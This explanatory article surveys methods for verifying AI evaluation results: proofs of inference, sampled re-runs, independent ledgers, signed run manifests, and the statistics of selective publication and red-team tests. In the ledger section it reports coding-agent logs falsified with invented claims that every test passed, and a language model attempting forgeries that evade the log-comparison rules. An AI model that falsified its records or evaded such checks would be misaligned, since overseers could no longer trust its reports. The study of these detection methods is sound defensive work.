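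Making the proof takes a lot of computation. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares published systems. An early one, ZKML, needed about an hour on 128 processor cores and a terabyte of memory for a model with 81 million parameters. The largest model in the comparison is a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. The 2024 system zkLLM took 803 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 GPU to prove a single pass of that model over 2,048 tokens. The pass itself would take the same kind of GPU less than a second.

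A model needs a separate pass for each token it writes, but checking a finished answer takes only one pass, because the model can compute the probabilities at every position at once. A proof for p3 would therefore take about 13 minutes on a model of that size, and proofs for 500 benchmark prompts would take one GPU more than four and a half days.

Bicakci considers such proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. Cankaya is more hopeful, and assumes that a model 100 times larger would need only ten times as long per proof, because zkLLM's proving time grew with roughly the square root of model size. That extrapolates a long way from small models. If proving time instead grew in proportion to model size, one proof would take a single GPU about 22 hours.

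These proofs also use whole numbers, while language models normally calculate with rounded decimals. The conversion hardly affects the 13-billion-parameter model's average quality. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rises from 6.520 to 6.528. But the proved version might still answer p3 in different words from the version customers use.

### Re-running a random sample

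A simpler check is to run the model again with the same prompt and see whether it gives the recorded answer. Re-running every call would double the cost of the service, but a random sample can be enough. If a share p of the records is false and each check exposes a false record, n checks find at least one with probability

```
1 - (1 - p)^n
```

With 5% false records and 60 checks, this is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

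| Share of false records | 60 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 45.3% | 95.1% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 5.8% | 25.9% | 95.0% |

The total number of records hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample. Checking 60 records therefore gives as much assurance about a million calls as about ten thousand. The same arithmetic makes zero-knowledge proofs more practical. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs could make about 11,000 proofs a day at zkLLM's speed. If all of them succeeded, a verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's calls were false, however many calls there were.

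Sampling works against frequent cheating, but if only one record in 10,000 is false, 60 checks have a 0.6% chance of finding it. Anyone who doubts the entry for p3 should have that entry re-run.

The host also has to commit to its records before the verifier picks the sample, for example by publishing a Merkle root. Otherwise it could correct the chosen records and leave the rest. It must not be able to predict the sample either, or it could be honest only about the records it expected to be checked.

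Re-running the model requires its weights, which the developer won't give to the institute. Cankaya addresses this problem for a much harder case, an agreement on AI between rival governments that don't trust each other's chips, including TEEs:

1. Devices on the data centre's cables compute digests of the traffic to and from the AI servers. The verifier receives the digests, and the data centre's owner keeps the data.
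2. The verifier later picks digests at random, and the owner feeds the matching data into an isolated group of computers inside the data centre.
3. At least three sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, check the data against the digests and repeat the calculation.
4. The computers release a verdict only if all of them agree.

A computer that one side trusts may still need a fast chip that nobody trusts. The computer can give the chip the prompt and settings but withhold the recorded answer, so a compromised chip can't copy the answer and has to do the calculation to pass the check.

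An owner who can't supply data that matches a digest fails the check. If the re-run gives a different result, the parties have to investigate, because the cause could be a lie or a technical fault. The system is still only a design, and Cankaya published the draft to invite corrections. For the test of model-A, an auditor working on the developer's premises could do the same job with far less equipment, provided readers trust the auditor.

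### When an honest re-run gives another answer

An honest host can fail a re-run because computers round, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 leaves 100. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101.

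A GPU adds up thousands of numbers for each step of a language model. The order of the additions affects rounding, and it depends on the chip, the software and how many customers' requests the GPU processes together. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that token. This is why Cai and colleagues never got exact matches between commercial services and their own copies of the same models.

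Such mismatches can make sampling useless. If 1% of honest records fail to match, 60 checks have a 45% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A dishonest host could also blame every real mismatch on rounding.

One remedy is to repeat the original rounding exactly. According to Cankaya, the host has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the work among chips, the software versions and the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and it can be logged as a single number. Other hardware can then imitate the original order of additions. Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, but hasn't made the program efficient. Another system, Verde, fixes the order of additions in advance and gets identical results on several types of NVIDIA GPU.

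The alternative is to accept small differences. A statistical test such as DiFR checks whether the claimed model could plausibly have produced the recorded tokens, and can detect some compressed versions of that model. But a wider tolerance lets a host make more changes that look like rounding.

Random word choice causes a separate problem. The host has to record the random numbers it used, and if it can also choose them, it can try different ones until p3 leads to a refusal. Both a re-run and a zero-knowledge proof will confirm that refusal. The host could instead commit to a secret number before the test and derive the random choices from that number and a nonce supplied by the institute, so that neither party could steer the outcome.

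### From the tested model to the deployed one

An enclave, a proof and a re-run can each tie a result to particular weights. Customers also need to know that the service they pay for uses those weights, and each method requires a further step to show this.

In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave that serves customers fetches the audit statement from the public log and includes it in its own evidence. When the developer loads a model, the enclave computes the digest of the weights and stops if that digest differs from the audited model's. Each answer then comes with a signed statement that binds together the weights, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. A customer who received a password-guessing program could prove to a regulator that the audited model had written it.

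This requires the developer to run its whole service in enclaves, which may be too small for the full model. In Schnabl's design, an enclave can therefore compress the weights and sign the digests of both versions, so the developer can have the compressed model audited and deploy the full one. Schnabl and colleagues treat this audit as a valid approximation of auditing the full model. The signed digests show that one version came from the other, but not that the two behave alike, and the prototype's MMLU scores give some reason to doubt that they do.

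In the double-blind procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the parties check the enclave's measurement before they upload the weights, so the measurement can't identify the model. To connect the result to the public Gemini service, Google would have to let the enclave sign a digest of the uploaded weights and then show that its ordinary servers use the same weights.

With zero-knowledge proofs, the developer can prove the institute's answers against the commitment c, and later prove a random sample of customers' answers against the same c. Re-execution works similarly. If the host secretly sends 5% of customers' requests to a cheaper model, re-running 60 randomly chosen requests with the tested weights has about a 95% chance of exposing it, provided the two models' outputs can be told apart. The verifier has to draw the sample from all customers.

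Even with identical weights, model-A may behave differently for customers than it did in the test, because they may reach it through a system prompt and filters that were absent from the enclave. The two scores that Vals AI reported for Claude Fable 5 show that filters alone can have a large effect. The signed statement, proof or re-run therefore has to cover the system prompt, filters and settings as well as the weights. Whenever the developer changes one of these, the old digest no longer matches, and someone has to decide whether the institute must repeat the test.

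## Missing records and false statements

An evaluator can use every label correctly and still mislead readers by choosing which runs to publish. Suppose model-A passes a safety suite in 30% of runs, and the evaluator runs the suite ten times. The probability of at least one pass is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The evaluator can then publish only a passing run, with a genuine signature, timestamp, host receipt and hardware attestation, because the run took place.

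A pass picked from ten runs is very weak evidence that the model is safe. Suppose a safe model would pass the suite in 95% of runs, compared with 30% for model-A. If the institute ran the suite only once, a pass would be about 3.2 times (0.95/0.3) as likely from the safe model as from model-A. But ten runs of either model will almost always include at least one pass, so a pass picked from ten is only about 1.03 times as likely from the safe model. Readers who don't know about the other nine runs will use 3.2 instead of 1.03.

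Results can go missing from a record without anyone intending to hide them. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) examines AI systems that design, run and write up machine-learning experiments by themselves. Such a system can try many candidates quickly and keep the one with the best test score, which has the same effect as a researcher hiding the failures.

### Hidden variants on a leaderboard

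Developers can also select among models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found in a simulation that a weaker family of models could outrank a stronger one when only the weaker family's developer could test variants privately. Meta privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, ask how many hidden variants it would take to undermine a published lead over a competitor. A variant that is really no better than the competitor still has a 5% chance of passing the usual test of statistical significance by luck. If 27 such variants have leads that vary independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%.

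Variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so their scores rise and fall together. Testing 27 near-copies is therefore little more likely to produce a high score by luck than testing one. In Yang and Chen's examples, the best of 27 related variants needs the same lead to be convincing as the best of 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how strongly the scores correlate.

Only the developer can measure that correlation, because it keeps the losing variants private. Yang and Chen therefore calculate, for each assumed minimum correlation, the largest number of hidden variants at which the lead still counts as evidence. The calculation assumes that the developer fixed its variants beforehand, so it doesn't cover a developer who keeps adjusting a model in response to its benchmark scores.

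A model's lead on a leaderboard can be statistically insignificant even when its developer has hidden no variants. Yang and Chen checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of openly available models. In 391 pairs, the lead was too small to be statistically significant even if the developer had tested only one variant. In one of the other three pairs, the third-ranked model's lead would no longer be significant if its developer had tested three variants.

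### Two histories with the same records

Zhao proves that some claims are impossible to confirm from the records, however well those records are protected. The proof rests on three premises:

- The audited party writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records one that it didn't take.
- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party can't alter or forge these records.
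- A sound rule for judging claims calls a claim "supported" only if it is true and "contradicted" only if it is false. Otherwise it returns "undecidable".

To apply this to the institute, imagine that it published a refusal under p3 and claimed that model-A had refused every time the institute sent p3 on 3 March. In one history, the institute sent p3 once and got a refusal. In another, it sent p3 twice, got a refusal and a program, and left the program out. The published log is the same in both. The proof then takes four steps:

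1. The rule reads only the records, so it gives the same verdict in both histories.
2. "Supported" would be wrong in the history with the program.
3. "Contradicted" would be wrong in the history without it.
4. A sound rule must therefore return "undecidable".

Stronger cryptography would not help, because a signature, a hash chain or an outside timestamp covers only the entries that the institute submitted, and those are the same in both histories. To confirm the claim, readers need a record that would have been different if the institute had sent p3 again, such as the developer's complete list of requests from the institute's account. Even that list might not be enough, because the institute could have used another account. Zhao describes independent coverage as necessary and says that a sufficient condition would require more, such as a gateway that no action can bypass.

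If both histories produce the same log, the log can't make one more probable than the other. This is true even for auditors who accept some risk of error instead of requiring a rule that never makes mistakes. A reader who believes the institute anyway is relying on something else, such as its reputation.

### One exception is enough

Refuting a claim takes much less evidence. Suppose the developer produces a signed receipt showing that the institute sent a second request on 3 March and model-A answered p3 with a program. If the receipt is accurate, the claim that model-A refused every time is false, no matter how many other records are missing.

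A violation is harder to prove when it consists of an omission. In Zhao's worked example, a firm's policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before an AI agent sends it. The mail gateway's records show that the agent sent one such email to a press address, but the approval server has no approval for it. If the server's log is complete, this email alone contradicts the firm's claim that every email in March followed the policy. For another email, the firm lost the server's log for the relevant hour. The verdict on that email is "undecidable", because the lost log may have recorded an approval.

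Whether evaluators need a complete set of records depends on what they claim. One authenticated answer is enough to show that model-A can write a password guesser. To show that model-A always refused, or that it complied in 5% of attempts, the institute needs evidence about every attempt. Leaving out either refusals or programs would change the percentage.

### A record kept outside the harness

Dai and colleagues built a second record for coding agents and measured how well it exposes false logs. They call a record that rests only on its writer's word "hearsay". A separate process keeps their own record, the ledger, by watching what every harness has to do. It logs each request to the model, each reply, each program the agent starts and each file the agent changes.

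Software then compares the ledger with the harness's log. The harness left out any message that appears only in the ledger, and invented or changed any that appears only in the log.

Aider falsified 28 logs, and its hash chain still verified. The comparison found all 28. Fourteen were missing a reply from the model, and the other fourteen contained an invented paragraph claiming that every test had passed.

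Readers who had only the log found omissions especially hard to spot. The researchers asked a language model directly whether each log was a faithful account of the run. It flagged all 14 logs with the invented paragraph, but only 7 of the 14 with a missing reply. It also flagged 5 of 13 honest logs, so it could hardly tell logs with omissions from honest ones.

Two further tests used copies of logs that the researchers had altered in one place. The comparison software received each copy without the original.

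| Test | False logs found | Honest logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider falsifies its log during the run | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Altered logs in five formats, with some exemptions added later | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Altered logs from another vendor's model, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The exemptions cover text that the harness itself may legitimately write. In the test with five formats, the software would have flagged 37 honest logs under the exemptions named in advance. Most of these false alarms came from a tool's final output, which never goes back to the model. The researchers had exempted this output in one format and later extended the exemption to two more. The last row of the table is therefore the best evidence, because nobody could adjust the rules after seeing those logs.

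Dai and colleagues also gave a language model the comparison rules and asked it to add a falsehood that the rules would miss. The model failed in all 65 attempts that used new text but succeeded in all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same log, because the software checked only whether that sentence had occurred at all. In the institute's log, a forger could do the same by copying model-A's refusal of p2 into the entry for p3. The researchers then changed the rule so that each ledger entry could match only one log entry. The model failed in all 50 attempts against the new rule, but the rule also flagged 2 of 21 genuine logs from another harness.

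The software doesn't compare the prompts that the harness writes. An evaluation log contains both prompts and answers, so an evaluator would have to extend the comparison to cover prompts before using it on a log like the institute's.

### Can readers rely on the second writer?

Zhao's premise that independent writers are accurate can fail in several ways, some of which involve no dishonesty by the writer. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues inserted software that would change any failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log. The ledger recorded the false result as part of the traffic with the model, but it also separately recorded the test program's exit code, which shows whether the program succeeded. The exit code exposed the false result in all 11 runs that had a failed result to change, and the 14 control runs produced no false alarms.

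Whoever operates the ledger can rewrite it. To check whether the ledger had been altered, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the ledger byte for byte. Like a host's receipts, these copies are weaker evidence when the provider's own model is being tested.

An accurate record may also fail to show who performed an action. In Zhao's example, the gateway shows a fourth email that is missing from the agent's signed log. But people could use the agent's account too, so the gateway's record doesn't show that the agent sent the email. If the developer's records show twenty requests with p3 from the institute's account, some may have come from a colleague preparing a demonstration.

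A missing record is weak evidence that something didn't happen. Abak warns that a missing receipt doesn't prove that a message never arrived, and in Sello a call to a service that doesn't participate leaves no receipt. The developer can't use a call's absence from its request list to argue that the institute invented the call unless it can show that the list is complete.

Zhao also assumes that the audited party never invents an action, but aider invented one in half of the falsified runs. If the institute might have invented the program under p3, it can't use its own log to refute the developer's claim that model-A refused. It would need the host's receipt.

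If the institute operates the ledgers, it can delete a whole run together with that run's ledger, and the remaining runs will all pass the comparison. Readers can notice the gap only if they know how many runs to expect.

### Listing the runs in advance

ClaimReceipt, Zhu and Chang's receipt format, deals with missing runs by having the evaluator issue a manifest, a signed list of planned runs, before starting. The manifest also fixes the conditions to compare, what may differ between them, when the evaluator may retry, and how the evaluator will calculate the result. The institute's manifest might list five attempts at each of the four prompts. Readers would then expect twenty final receipts, including any for failed attempts.

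Zhu and Chang separate four layers that people often combine under the name "audit log":

- **Transport integrity** concerns whether anyone changed the stored bytes. Signatures and hash chains belong here.
- **Semantic evidence** consists of the data that a reader needs to recalculate a result.
- **Experiment coverage** compares the receipts with the list in the manifest.
- **External truth** lies outside the system. No receipt can show that a simulated customer resembles a real one, or reveal an event that never reached the recording software.

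Their test for semantic evidence resembles Zhao's argument. Evidence is sufficient for a claim if, for any two possible runs t1 and t2,

```
evidence(t1) = evidence(t2)   implies   claim(t1) = claim(t2)
```

If a claim is true of one run and false of another, but both could leave the same evidence, a reader can't tell from that evidence whether the claim is true.

Zhu and Chang applied this test to simulated hotel sales between AI buyers and sellers. They chose twelve claims, such as claims about how much the buyer gained and whether two groups of sales differed only in the intended way.

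| Evidence that the evaluator keeps | Claims it settles |
|---|---|
| Final scores | 0 of 12 |
| Transcript and final scores | 0 of 12 |
| Generic signed receipt | 0 of 12 |
| Detailed receipt for each sale, with private data open to an auditor | 6 of 12 |
| Full ClaimReceipt record, with the manifest | 12 of 12 |

A generic receipt isn't enough to check a result because it omits the inputs. The buyer's gain depends on the price and on how much the buyer privately valued the room. If the receipt contains only the gain, the signature shows who reported that number, but nobody can recalculate it from the receipt.

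The researchers then ran their verifier on 1,392 records from an earlier study. It reproduced every step of the 600 sales with scripted sellers. For the other 792, it started from the recorded offers without running the language models again. It also reached the same five verdicts as an earlier manual audit. One verdict rejected a comparison of sales with and without a guardrail because the two groups had used different offer formats. Correct signatures on every sale would not have made that comparison valid. Zhu and Chang wrote the manifests after the runs, so this part of the study couldn't test whether any runs were missing.

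A new trial tested coverage, meaning whether every planned sale had a final receipt. It combined 15 buyer profiles with two conditions to make 30 planned sales. The operator signed a manifest listing all 30 and sent its digest to outside timestamp servers. The first sale received its ticket, a signed permission to start, five milliseconds after the servers confirmed the digest. The verifier confirmed coverage when it had all 30 final receipts. The researchers then withheld the last one. The other 29 still formed a valid chain, but the verifier reported coverage as inconclusive because the manifest listed 30 sales.

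In another test, the researchers kept every receipt but withheld the private data. The coverage check still passed, but the claims about buyers' and sellers' gains became inconclusive, as the researchers had predicted in a statement fixed beforehand. The whole system added 0.021% to the models' running time and 9.9 kilobytes per sale.

The results have important weaknesses. Zhu and Chang chose the twelve claims and designed the record to settle them, so the score of 12 out of 12 is weak evidence that it could settle claims that other people might make. One operator held the keys for the manifest, the tickets and the auditor's access, and could have used them together to cheat. All the sales took place in one simulation, with models from one family.

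Other people may also struggle to apply the specification. When Zhu and Chang asked a language model to judge eleven cases using it, only three answers matched their verifier's. They treat this result as exploratory because the first attempt ran out of space for an answer and they changed the procedure.

### Several manifests and private rehearsals

An evaluator could sign ten manifests, carry out ten complete trials and publish one. Each trial would pass the coverage check. Readers can prevent this by accepting only manifests that the evaluator registered in a public log under its own name before the trial. The nine unpublished trials would then be visible, unless the evaluator had registered their manifests under other names.

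The institute could still rehearse the evaluation privately before the registered run. If model-A passes by luck in 30% of runs, rehearsals don't help, because the registered run will still pass with probability 30%. They do help if the institute uses them to find wordings that model-A reliably refuses, or if it uses settings under which model-A always gives the same answer. A manifest therefore protects readers better against lucky runs than against favourably chosen prompts.

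*LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a contest whose organisers keep the tasks sealed so that developers can't rehearse on them. After publishing the results, the organisers would release the tasks, the scoring programs and the harness. They would also publish a list of the runs, with the number of failures and the reason for each exclusion. Readers could then question an exclusion, but they would still depend on the organisers to list every one.

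Software that reads such lists must not treat a missing entry as a success. Abak's experimental format for evaluation results keeps "not run" as a separate state that can't become a pass, and marks a result with no evidence as "not measured".

### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically for as long as it exists. This requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

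Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't name the records that would settle a particular claim or say who must write them. An operator might record events automatically and still have only its own account when someone disputes what its system did. Article 12 also concerns logs from high-risk systems in use, so it doesn't require an institute to publish all its test runs.

Zhao recommends that guidance specify a second writer to record each kind of consequential action, and that operators regularly compare the two writers' records. The second record may hold personal data, so it should contain only the fields needed for the comparison.

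### A genuine result can be weak evidence

A complete and honest record may still support few conclusions. Zhao gives an example from CatchBench, a benchmark by the same researchers for methods that detect AI agents with more access than they need. A script reproduces the benchmark's published results byte for byte, but on one of its six data sources, a rule that looks only at the order of items in an agent's configuration gets a perfect score. That score reflects how the data was built, so it gives no reason to expect the rule to work on a real agent.

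Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a reader can learn from a test with no harmful answers. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 0.1% or 0.05% of prompts, and it gets through 520 prompts without one. The likelihood ratio compares how probable this clean result is at the higher rate and at the lower rate:

```
((1 - 0.001) / (1 - 0.0005))^520 = 0.77
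```

A reader who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now give the higher one a probability of about 44%. Even if the alternative were a perfectly safe model, the likelihood ratio would be 0.59, which is still weak evidence.

The same clean result is strong evidence when the harm rates being compared are higher. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, the ratio is about 0.07, and the probability of the 1% rate falls from 50% to about 7%. The next table gives the chance that a model produces no harmful answers in a test of each size. The last column gives how many prompts a clean result needs to shift the odds tenfold towards a model with half the harm rate.

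| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | Prompts for a tenfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 46,049 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100. Suites of this size can give useful evidence about harms that occur in 1% of answers, but very little about harms that occur in 0.01%. Kaur assumed these rates for the calculation because few developers publish measured ones.

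The figures also depend on the prompts being independent, but many benchmarks contain several versions of the same request. If prompts come in groups of ten and results within each group have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

A reader also has to know what the evaluator counted. Kaur notes that Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model described 328 test prompts, four of which led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But the company had sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which matters more to users, and a signature on the report wouldn't supply the missing number.

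A large sample can still be unrepresentative. Kaur compared the prompts in two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Unless there is reason to think a model behaves similarly on both, a clean benchmark result doesn't put an upper limit on harm in ordinary use. The comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks, because the queries came from ordinary users.

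A skilled attack can provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. Kaur gives a hypothetical attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails once against a model, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. If it instead succeeded against 85% of safe models, a failure would multiply those odds by only 1.5. If an evaluator reports only the 90%, readers can't tell these cases apart. To measure the success rates, evaluators need reference models, including one they already know is unsafe.

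The weaker a test is, the more easily an evaluator can get a clean log by repeating the test and hiding the other runs. A model that answers 0.1% of prompts harmfully has a 59% chance of getting through 520 prompts without a harmful answer, so an evaluator who runs the test three times in secret has a 93% chance of getting at least one clean log to publish. If the model answers 1% of prompts harmfully, a hundred secret runs give only a 42% chance.
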